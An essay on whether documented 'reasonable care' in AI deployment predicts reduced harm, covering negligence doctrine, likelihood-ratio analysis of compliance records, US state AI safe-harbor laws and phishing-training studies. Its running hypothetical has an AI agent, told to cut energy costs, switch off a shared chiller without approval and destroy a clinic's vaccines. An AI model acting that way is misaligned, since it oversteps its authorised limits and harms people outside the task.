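# Does documented reasonable care in AI deployment track actual reductions in harm?

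## What reasonable care is and how a record can prove it

Negligence is legal fault for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person or company would take in the circumstances. In the United States it is mostly common law, which judges develop case by case, so it applies to a new technology before any legislature has acted. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it should be the main basis on which courts hold AI developers liable for injuries. A company facing such a claim usually answers with records of care, such as policies, training logs, signed statements, test results and audit reports. But a company can have records for precautions it never took, and some precautions go unrecorded. Anyone who has to judge a company from its files therefore needs evidence on whether such records go with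 less harm.

In a hypothetical case, a property company gives an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own, control of the power and cooling in a block of warehouses, with instructions to keep the electricity bill down. One weekend the agent switches off a chiller that also serves the building next door, and a clinic there loses $80,000 worth of vaccines. The clinic sues, and the company produces an AI policy requiring a member of staff to approve any change to critical equipment, a log showing that 97% of staff finished a course on using AI safely, and an attestation (a signed statement) from the head of operations that the approval step was working. What do these documents prove about the care the company took?

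The policy only partly helps the company. It is evidence that managers foresaw this kind of accident and thought an approval step was feasible. If the agent acted without approval, the clinic's lawyer will want the jury to read the policy at least as much as the company's lawyer does.

### The four elements

According to Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the clinic has to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the clinic suffered an injury of a kind the courts compensate. The standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning a likelihood of more than 50%.

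Duty is usually easy to establish, because modern courts define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. An exception that matters for AI developers is that a company generally has no duty to stop third parties from doing harm, unless it has a special relationship with them or has made the danger worse. Damage is simple to show in the clinic's case, because spoiled vaccines are damaged property. If the clinic had only lost a day's trade because of the agent, many courts would have dismissed the claim as pure economic loss. If nobody is harmed, there is no claim, so court judgments undercount careless conduct. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nothing, who may get a ticket but is not negligent.

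To prove causation, the clinic must show that the loss would not have happened without the company's failure, and that the loss was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it. If the employee on call would have approved every request within seconds without reading it, the company could argue that the missing approval step made no difference. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that no theory of negligence makes people pay for harm that greater care could not have prevented, and that the errors of many AI tools are hard for their users to foresee or even recognise. He expects injured people to lose such cases regularly, even if AI reduces the total number of injuries.

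Documents can help show whether a developer breached its duty of care, which is judged by an objective test. In Choi's account, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a technique in common use, but it need not have adopted cutting-edge research. Breach is difficult to prove from outside a company. As a partial remedy, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly defies legitimate expectations of safety, the injured person should reach the jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A company could then no longer win simply because the other side lacked access to its files, and its defense would depend much more on its own records.

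### Putting a price on precaution

How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier along with five other barges, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. The man in charge of her had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Care is lacking when

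B < P × L.

In the warehouse, suppose that an approval step costs $1,500 a year in staff time, that without it the agent has a 5% chance each year of shutting off something vital, and that the loss would be $80,000. Then P × L is $4,000 a year. Strictly, the burden should be compared only with the part of that loss that the step would prevent. If the step catches three errors in four, it saves $3,000 a year, and a company that leaves it out has failed to take reasonable care. If it catches only one in ten, because a tired employee clicks "yes" to everything, it saves $400 and isn't worth its cost. If it is written down but never carried out, it saves nothing. In either of those cases, a sensible company would look for something better, such as a lock that the agent cannot override.

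Real cases seldom come with such figures. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the harbor was crowded, the January days were short, and wartime crews were constantly moving barges in haste. He concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, even though the man had tied the barge up properly before leaving.

Hand's division of the damages also shows how causation limits liability for carelessness. The absent man could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so his employer recovered in full for the blow from the propeller. But he could have noticed the leak and called two nearby tugs that had pumps, so the employer had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

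### Why following the custom is not enough

Companies often defend themselves by showing that they followed common practice in their trade or met a published standard. Courts consider this evidence but don't treat it as conclusive. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another case about tugs. In March 1928 two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey after the tugs towing them missed a radio forecast that would have sent them into shelter. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, after hearing an earlier, milder report or following those that had. Only one tug line routinely supplied its vessels with receivers, and the owner argued in effect that going without a device the trade had not generally adopted could not be careless. Hand rejected the argument. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"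 in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The opinion is a little narrower than its reputation suggests, because Hand also found that there was no settled custom about receivers. Fifteen years later, in the barge case, he left open the possibility that custom should control whether a barge needs a man aboard at night.

The same rule appears in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow. Its section on custom, quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, treats compliance with custom as evidence that conduct was not negligent but lets the jury find negligence anyway. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Obeying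 the statute does not automatically clear a person of negligence, because a statute sets only a minimum and a sensible company may have to do more.

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms and found throughout that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself. The set of cases is fairly small and leaves out unreported ones, so it is better evidence of how judges reason than of how often defendants win. The decisions turned on what a party offered the standard to prove, whether it applied to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. In the tug case, a federal statute on ship radios missed the relevant risk. It required a transmitter for calling for help, so a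 tug could have complied fully and still not have heard the forecast.

The newness of AI is a further reason to discount custom. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom deserves respect because it reflects what a trade has learned from its accidents, and companies working with a new technology have had little time to learn. AI companies can already point to published frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Following them may suggest prudence, but two companies could both follow the NIST framework and end up with very different levels of safety. As Choi notes, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and concedes that there is no consensus on how to measure the risks reliably.

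Courts have traditionally let custom decide what counts as reasonable care only for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, judging them by what their profession customarily does. If courts judged AI developers the same way, proof that a developer followed the usual practice would largely establish a defense. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, favors this approach only for the parts of AI work where experts cannot agree and must use their discretion. In the short term, Choi would make developers liable regardless of fault. Medical malpractice law is moving away from the old rule. In 2024, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute adopted a "reasonable physician" test, which custom informs but does not determine.

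Some courts go further and keep evidence of compliance from the jury. In *Evidence of Compliance*, Wittlin (2024) discusses a 2023 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court did so for claims about defective products. Those claims concern the product rather than the maker's conduct, so the ruling does not apply to ordinary negligence. But Wittlin also asks whether the party offering the evidence has given the jury a way to tell how much it is worth, and that question applies to any record of care. A certificate does not give the jury a way to tell if it comes with no account of what the certifier examined.

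### From the document to the harm

A record of care may document what a company intends, what it has done, what an individual believes, what a measurement showed, or what an outsider found. Any of these records can be accurate even when harm occurs.

| Kind of record | Example from the warehouse | How it can be accurate and the harm still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The AI policy | Nobody built the approval step into the agent's software |
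| Activity | The training log | Staff clicked through the course, or it never mentioned shared equipment |
| Belief | The signed attestation | The head of operations was sincere and had not checked |
| Results | A test in which the agent tried 200 times to change critical equipment without approval and failed each time | The test's list of critical equipment left out the chiller |
| Outside checking | An auditor's report | The auditor read the policy and never tried the control |

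The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. Confirming that a policy exists shows only what the company said it intended to do, whereas trying to get the agent past the approval step produces a test result that the company had less chance to influence.

A document reduces harm only if three conditions hold. First, it has to lead to a working control. If the document says an agent needs approval before acting, somebody must build software that blocks the agent until approval is given. Second, the control has to change behavior, so that the employee who receives an approval request stops and looks at it. Third, the changed behavior has to address the accidents that occur. An employee who carefully checks every change to the lighting prevents very little harm if few accidents involve lighting.

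The tows lost in 1928 show failures at nearly every point. Both tugs carried radio receivers, but these belonged to the masters, the owner neither supplied nor supervised them, and they did not work on the night in question. An inventory listing a receiver on each tug would still have been correct. Hand also found that the examinations of the barges' pumps had been "perfunctory" and that proper ones would have prevented the loss. One barge's steam pump burst its tubes, and nobody could man the hand pump. On the other, a temporary bulkhead gave way and coal clogged the pump's suction. A log of the pump inspections would have accurately recorded checks that protected nobody.

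If each of the three links held 80% of the time and their failures were independent, the whole chain would hold about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice, a company that neglects one link probably neglects the others, so failures cluster and the figure across all companies would lie between 51% and 80%. A company can also be safe without the first link, as when a small firm has no policy but its engineer has put a hard lock on the chiller.

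### How much a record should change one's mind

Evidential weight is how far a record should change one's belief that a company is careful. Its measure is the likelihood ratio: the chance that a careful company produces the record, divided by the chance that a careless one does. Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, used this ratio to explain what lawyers mean by relevance. The rule for updating a belief is

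odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before,

where the odds of something with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). In Lempert's example a juror thinks it 50% likely, or odds of 1 to 1, that the defendant committed a crime. The jury then learns that the culprit's blood is type A, that the defendant's is too, and that half of the possible suspects share it. The evidence is certain if the defendant is guilty and 50% likely if not, so the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 1, and the probability rises to 67%. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is irrelevant. Lempert notes that negligence can take the place of guilt in the formula.

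The same reasoning applies to records, shown here with invented figures. Suppose half of 200 companies are careful and half are careless, so the probability that any one company is careful starts at 50%. Seventy percent of the careful companies have a written AI policy, and so do 60% of the careless ones, because a policy is easy to copy. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.17. Of the 130 companies with a policy, 70 are careful, so having a policy raises the probability from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose that 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones pass a demanding test of their AI agent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Of the 100 companies that pass, 80 are careful, so starting again from 50%, passing raises the probability to 80%.

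By the same arithmetic, the lack of a record is also evidence. Thirty percent of the careful companies and 40% of the careless ones have no policy, a ratio of 0.75, so finding no policy lowers the probability that a company is careful to 43%. Failing the test lowers it to 20%.

The ratio depends almost entirely on its denominator, the share of careless companies that hold the same document, which is the number a court is least likely to have. Lempert calls a mistake about this number an estimation problem. A juror who thinks that only 6% of careless companies have a written policy, when the truth is 60%, will put the ratio at nearly 12 and be 92% sure that the company is careful.

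The share of companies that are careful also matters. In the example, 80% of careful companies pass the test and 80% of companies that pass are careful, but the two figures match only because of the numbers chosen. If just one company in ten were careful, a pass would raise the probability that a company is careful from 10% to 31%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes both mistakes, confusing the two directions of a conditional probability and ignoring the starting probability, and gives real trials in which they occurred.

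Treating the documents in a thick compliance file as independent evidence overstates what they prove. At the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, an expert witness took the chance of one such natural death, 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million, as though two deaths in one family could not have a common cause. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. A policy, a log and an attestation from one compliance department also have a common cause. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.17 and they were independent, together they would raise the probability that the company took reasonable care from 50% to 61%. But a company that has hired someone to write the policy will very likely have the other two documents, so those add little. Pandya (2025), in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, makes the general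 point that an item's value as evidence depends on what the jury has already seen.

A clean history can also be weak evidence of care when serious accidents are rare, because a careless company can go many years without one. Suppose a careless company has a 5% chance of a serious accident in any year and a careful one has a 1% chance. The careful company is then only 1.04 times as likely as the careless one to have a clean year (99% against 95%), and about 1.5 times as likely to have ten in a row.

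Weak evidence can still decide a case. Suppose that after hearing everything else, the jury thinks there is a 53% chance that the property company was careless. Evidence of a policy, with a likelihood ratio of 1.17 in the company's favor, lowers that to 49%, so the clinic loses.

Courts are unlikely to do these calculations explicitly. Legal probabilism, the analysis of trials with probability theory, is a minority view among legal scholars, and Lempert meant the formula to help people think clearly about the rules, not for juries to use. Many people also object to basing a verdict on statistics alone, however high the probability. The clinic's claim is about one chiller on one weekend, whereas the tendency of careful companies to have policies is a fact about companies in general. A log showing that the approval step blocked the agent on each of the preceding thirty nights is much more relevant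 to what the jury has to decide, and a log from the night itself is more relevant than that.

### Predicting safety and causing it

It is easy to confuse whether having a record predicts that a company is safe with whether requiring the record makes companies safer. Suppose 2% of companies with a safety certificate injure someone in a given year, compared with 4% of companies without one. The certificate predicts safety, but two explanations fit these figures equally well. Earning the certificate may uncover faults that companies then fix. Or companies that were already safe may have obtained the certificate because it was easy for them to get, which would be a selection effect. In that case, requiring the other companies to get certified would leave their rate at 4%. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to follow the same companies before and after they obtain the certificate,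 with others for comparison, or, better, find a setting where chance decided which companies had to have it.

A record can help a jury decide whether a company was careful even if it only predicts care. A legislature deciding whether to require the record needs to know whether keeping it makes companies safer. But requiring the record can make it less useful to juries. If the law compelled every company to write an AI policy, careful and careless companies alike would have one. The likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, and a jury would learn nothing from seeing the policy, even if writing it had made some companies safer. Statutes that reward a record with a legal defense have a similar effect, because careless companies have the most to gain from the defense, and each one that acquires the record brings the ratio nearer to 1.

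## How AI laws turn records into legal defenses

Without a statute, a jury gives a company's records whatever weight it thinks they deserve. A legislature can set that weight in advance. It can have courts presume that a company with certain documents took reasonable care, let the company defeat a claim by producing them, or bar the claim altogether. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbor if it shields a company from liability when the company meets stated conditions. Since 2024, US state legislators have written AI laws and bills of all three types.

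A statute that fixes a record's legal weight is risky when careless companies can easily obtain the record. In the earlier invented example, 70 of 100 careful companies and 60 of 100 careless ones had a written AI policy. If a statute made the policy a complete defense, 60 careless companies would escape liability for accidents they should have prevented, and 30 careful ones would lack that defense. If the defense instead depended on the demanding test, which 80 careful companies and 20 careless ones passed, only 20 careless companies would escape liability.

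### Laws that demand records and give no defense

Three states require records from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, without offering a legal defense in return. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from an audit requirement in Illinois.

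A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes the severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it must also publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state and file disclosure statements. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The Illinois law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

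From 2028, large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year. Akerman, a law firm, says the auditor's job is to verify that the developer complies with the policies it has disclosed. A developer could therefore pass by following weak policies.

How informative these documents are will depend on what developers put in them, but either side in a negligence case can use them as ordinary evidence, as with the warehouse company's policy. Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that SB 315 and the RAISE Act expressly bar private suits for violations, while SB 53 does not. Such a bar stops someone from suing over a missing framework, but it does not give the developer a defense when someone sues over an injury.

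### Credit at sentencing

A record can also reduce the penalty without affecting liability. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, in force since 1991, a judge calculates a convicted company's fine from a base amount and a culpability score. The score starts at 5, and the judge subtracts 3 points if the company had an effective compliance and ethics program at the time of the crime. With no other adjustments, this lowers the fine range from 1–2 times the base amount to 0.4–0.8 times. On a base of $10 million, the company would face a fine of $4–8 million instead of $10–20 million.

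To earn this credit, the company needs a policy backed by board oversight, training, monitoring and auditing, a safe way for staff to report wrongdoing, discipline for offenders, and a proper response when it discovers a crime. The judge must also find that the compliance program was generally effective at preventing and detecting crime, although one failure does not rule that out. The company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offense, and usually loses it if senior managers took part.

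In a 2022 review of the guidelines' first thirty years, the US Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 had received the reduction. Roughly nine in ten of those sentenced had no compliance program.

These figures are not good evidence that compliance programs fail, because they cover only convicted companies. A company whose program works may never commit a crime, and prosecutors may decline to charge one that finds an offense and reports it. The figures do show that when judges must decide whether a program was effective after it failed to stop a crime, having the documents rarely persuades them.

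### A presumption of reasonable care

A rebuttable presumption is something a court takes as true until the other side disproves it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have been the first big test of such a presumption for AI. The law covered "high-risk" systems, those used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers (organizations that use an AI system) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

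A deployer had to run a risk management program, judged partly against the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. The assessment covered the system's purpose, the risks of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce them, and any metrics the deployer used to evaluate performance. Developers had to document their systems for deployers. If a company had met these and the law's other requirements, a court would have presumed that it used reasonable care. The state attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, would have had to show otherwise.

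That presumption probably protected companies less than it appears to, because an attorney general who accuses a company of carelessness has to prove it anyway. Under the usual American rule, a presumption requires the other side to produce some contrary evidence but does not raise the standard of proof. An attorney general with a winning case would already have that evidence. The presumption might still have influenced a hesitant judge or made settlements cheaper.

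Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, so the law's duty of care was never tested. After the legislature pushed the start date back to June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it drops the duty of care and the risk assessments and instead requires notices, explanations and a right to human review. Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years.

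The replacement requires less documentation of risk, but it also sets a standard for human review, and documentation often hides inadequate review. The person who reviews an automated decision must have the authority to override it, be trained for the task, look at the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the system's output. An employee who clicked "yes" to every request from the warehouse agent would fail that standard, even if the log of approvals were complete.

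Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), in force since January 1, 2026, courts presume, without requiring any record, that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". It is hard to see what this presumption adds, because the chapter's main prohibitions concern deliberate misconduct, such as developing an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and none of them mentions reasonable care.

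### Defenses the company has to prove

An affirmative defense moves the burden of proof to the company but offers it more protection. A company that proves it met the conditions wins even if the other side has proved its whole case.

The best-known American model is a cybersecurity law, Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which gives a business a defense to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 family. The standard for an adequate program depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of tools and its resources. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its program. Ohio's legislators presented the law as an incentive for voluntary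 improvement and declined to set a minimum standard.

To use the defense, an Ohio company has to "comply with" its written program. If the program requires two-step login for administrators, and an intruder got in through an administrator's account without it, the company may not have the defense. The injured customers would still need access to the company's files to find out whether it had followed its program.

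Utah applied the same idea to AI in 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), also called HB 452, regulate chatbots that offer something resembling therapy. To use the defense, a supplier must prove that it

- created, maintained and implemented a written policy with the required contents;
- keeps documentation on the underlying models, training data, health privacy compliance, data sharing and continuing work on safety;
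- filed the policy with the state's professional licensing division; and
- complied with everything in the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation.

The policy must cover fifteen procedures, including involving licensed therapists, giving users a way to report harmful conversations, and responding in real time to acute risk of physical harm. One procedure comes close to a safety standard, because the supplier must describe how it tests the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human.

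Utah's defense applies only to actions under two provisions of the state's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct, such as practicing without a license. A supplier that sells users' health data or hides advertising in conversations cannot use the defense against the separate penalties for those violations. The defense also does not defeat a negligence claim by an injured user, although a supplier could still offer its policy to a jury as ordinary evidence.

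A supplier must follow its filed policy to keep the defense, so it can't file a good policy and then ignore it. But this requirement also gives suppliers a reason to draft cautiously. A supplier that promises a human response to every suicidal message within two minutes loses the defense if a response takes three, but it would probably keep the defense if it had only promised to "respond promptly". The defense section does not require the division to approve a policy before the supplier can rely on it.

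### What Texas companies get for following NIST

TRAIGA has its own defense, and law firms differ on how a company qualifies for it. Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as a separate safe harbor from discovering a violation through testing. On that reading, documented compliance with the framework alone would protect a company from the state's penalties.

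The text does not support this. A defendant escapes liability if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of four routes:

1. feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes there has been a violation;
2. testing, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave;
3. following guidelines set by state agencies;
4. an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

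Compliance with NIST is a condition on the fourth route, which covers a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review process. If compliance were a defense by itself, the words "an internal review process" would be unnecessary. The codified version, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), has the same wording. A company that follows NIST perfectly but never finds its own violation therefore gets no protection from this clause. Companies that find the violation through testing don't need to comply with NIST to use the defense.

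Colorado's repealed act had a similar defense with tougher conditions. The company had to discover the violation through feedback, testing or internal review, cure it, and in every case comply with a recognized framework. The Texas defense does not mention a cure. Read literally, its first route might cover a company that learned of the problem from a customer complaint and did nothing, though a court might not accept that reading.

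Under a separate Texas provision on repairs, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation, documents how it did so and changes its policies where necessary. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be cured, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. Only the attorney general can bring these actions, though licensing agencies can impose follow-up sanctions. The defense applies to these actions and not to negligence suits, so it would not block the clinic's suit in the warehouse case.

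### Immunity for the largest disasters

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, went furthest. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

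The first document was a safety and security protocol, with high-level summaries of the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security practices. The developer had to have followed it before releasing the model. The second was a transparency report summarizing the test results and the steps taken to address any risks. The developer could redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets. It needed neither document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

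The bill did not specify who had to prove these conditions. In practice, a victim would have had to show at least recklessness, which generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk. If a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion disaster by two percentage points, it prevents $40 million in expected harm, so leaving it out is careless under Hand's formula. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published its documents would have paid nothing for that carelessness unless it was also reckless. The threshold also meant, oddly, that a careless developer could still have been sued over an attack that injured 90 people but not over one that injured 900.

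OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice argued that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted a federal framework. The bill fitted that aim because developers could commit to European Union safety rules, or agree to let a federal agency evaluate their models, instead of meeting the bill's own publication requirements. It would also have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. Lehane (2025) had proposed a similar idea for OpenAI the previous August in a letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law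 Compliance*.

Critics objected to how little the developer had to do in return. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called it a very weak requirement in exchange for near total protection (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring intent or recklessness sets the bar very low. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a Wired report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). As the group described it, the poll question left out the bill's conditions, so the result is weak evidence of what people thought of the bill.

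The critics had the stronger argument, because California already required large developers to publish very similar documents. SB 3444 even treated a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's substantially similar framework. Publishing safety information is useful, and a legislature might reasonably offer legal protection in exchange if developers would otherwise keep it secret. But Illinois would have given up its residents' negligence claims for documents that the same companies had to produce anyway.

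In May, OpenAI changed its position on SB 3444. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote in testimony that Transformer obtained and reported in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Niedermeyer explained that the company had backed the bill because it helped to harmonize safety rules, and had been silent on the safe harbor. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which did not require anyone to publish anything and only made publication a condition of immunity. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

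SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the bill's last deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it as in committee in July. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. SB 315 requires the documents and also an audit, and it gives no immunity.

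### Do any of the defenses depend on a measured result?

None of these rules requires a company to show that its system reached a stated level of safety or caused less harm than others.

| Rule | What the company gains | Where measurement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Federal sentencing guidelines | A lower fine | The judge decides whether the program was generally effective, without a numerical test |
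| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed) | A presumption of reasonable care | The assessment had to list any performance metrics, but the system did not have to score well on them |
| Ohio's 2018 act | A defense to tort claims after a data breach | None required, beyond what the chosen framework asks for |
| Utah HB 452 | A defense to certain licensing charges | The policy must describe testing against the risk of human therapy, but the supplier chooses the test |
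| Texas TRAIGA | A defense to state penalties | A test counts if it reveals a violation |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Immunity for critical harms | The developer had to summarize its test results, however bad they were |

Among the enacted AI laws, Utah's comes closest to making the defense depend on measured results. If a supplier's filed policy commits it to withdrawing a chatbot that scores below a certain level, whether the supplier keeps the defense depends on the score. But the supplier writes the policy and can leave that commitment out. Under SB 3444, a developer could have reported that its model crossed a danger threshold and released it anyway, provided its protocol listed only actions it *may* take. A victim might then have used the report to help prove recklessness, which would have given developers a reason to describe bad results vaguely.

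Lawmakers have respectable reasons to rely on process. A company can check in advance whether it has a written program, and a court can check afterwards without settling a scientific dispute. Experts also disagree on how to measure many AI risks, as NIST acknowledges, and a pass mark written into a statute could be obsolete within months. These reasons justify giving companies credit for process, but they are weaker grounds for making it a complete defense, because the certainty this gives a company disadvantages the people it injures.

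A legal defense based on test results would also be imperfect. Suppose a statute protected the property company only if its warehouse agent had made 200 independent attempts to change critical equipment without approval and failed every time. An agent that got past the control 1.5% of the time would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and the test would not cover the chiller if nobody had listed it as critical. But a company with no working control would almost certainly fail the test, even though it could meet a requirement for a written policy in an afternoon.

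Legislators who don't want to choose a pass mark could build on the Texas and Colorado defenses, which protect companies that find their own faults. Careless companies seldom look for faults, so they have a harder time producing a dated record of a failed test, a repair and a passed retest than producing a policy. Colorado's repealed version is the better starting point because it also required a repair, whereas Texas protects the company once it has found the fault.

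## Whether completed security training makes staff safer

Training logs are one of the most common records of care, and researchers can compare them with what staff do afterwards. Many companies that teach employees to recognize malicious emails also send them fake ones and record who clicks. When employees are randomly assigned to receive the training or not, the training probably caused any sizable difference in click rates between the two groups.

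Phishing means sending messages to trick people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software. Companies train staff against it in two main ways. Annual awareness training is a compulsory online course, usually videos and a quiz, which the personnel system assigns and marks as complete. In embedded training, the company sends staff a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake and offers a short lesson.

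Employers run much of this training because outside bodies require or encourage it. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) lists the US health privacy law HIPAA, the EU's data protection regulation and the payment card industry's security standard among the rules that do so. Grant Ho, a computer scientist, told the University of Chicago that employees almost everywhere must take an annual course "as a result of insurance or regulatory requirements". A completion rate suits insurers and regulators because they can check it without testing anyone.

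### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most informative test ran for eight months in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, covers 19,789 employees, who each received one fake phishing email a month from a set of ten. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked got a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive set of questions, and either general or based on the email that had fooled them. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error page.

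Across all the emails, the trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. After adjusting for the choice of email and other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the wording of the email mattered far more. When the message was about their Outlook password, 1.8% of recipients clicked, compared with 30.8% when it was about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

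A small average reduction in clicking is worth even less because an attacker may need only one click. If a phishing email reaches ten people who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 65%. Lowering each person's chance to 8.3% reduces that to 58%. If the email reaches 100 people, at least one will almost certainly click at either rate.

Every employee had to take the annual course, so the researchers had no untrained group and instead compared employees by how long ago they had finished it. On average, 84% were up to date when a fake email arrived. Employees who had finished the course in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Each extra 30 days since the course was associated with 0.2% lower odds of clicking, the opposite of what would be expected if the training helped, but this was not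 distinguishable from zero.

That comparison could not detect a benefit that never fades, such as a lasting lesson from an employee's first course. But earlier studies found that what people learn from awareness training wears off within months, so the comparison should have shown some benefit if the course was useful. Staff who finish on time are probably more conscientious than those who don't, which should have made the course look better than it was.

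Few people read the embedded lessons. More than half of visits to the lesson page ended within ten seconds, though software that blocks scripts may explain some of the visits logged at zero seconds. Employees completed only 24% of the lessons. Completion was about as low the first time, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the reason. The lessons also missed most of the staff. In a typical exercise about 10% of recipients clicked, so the other 90% got no lesson that month, although many of them would click later.

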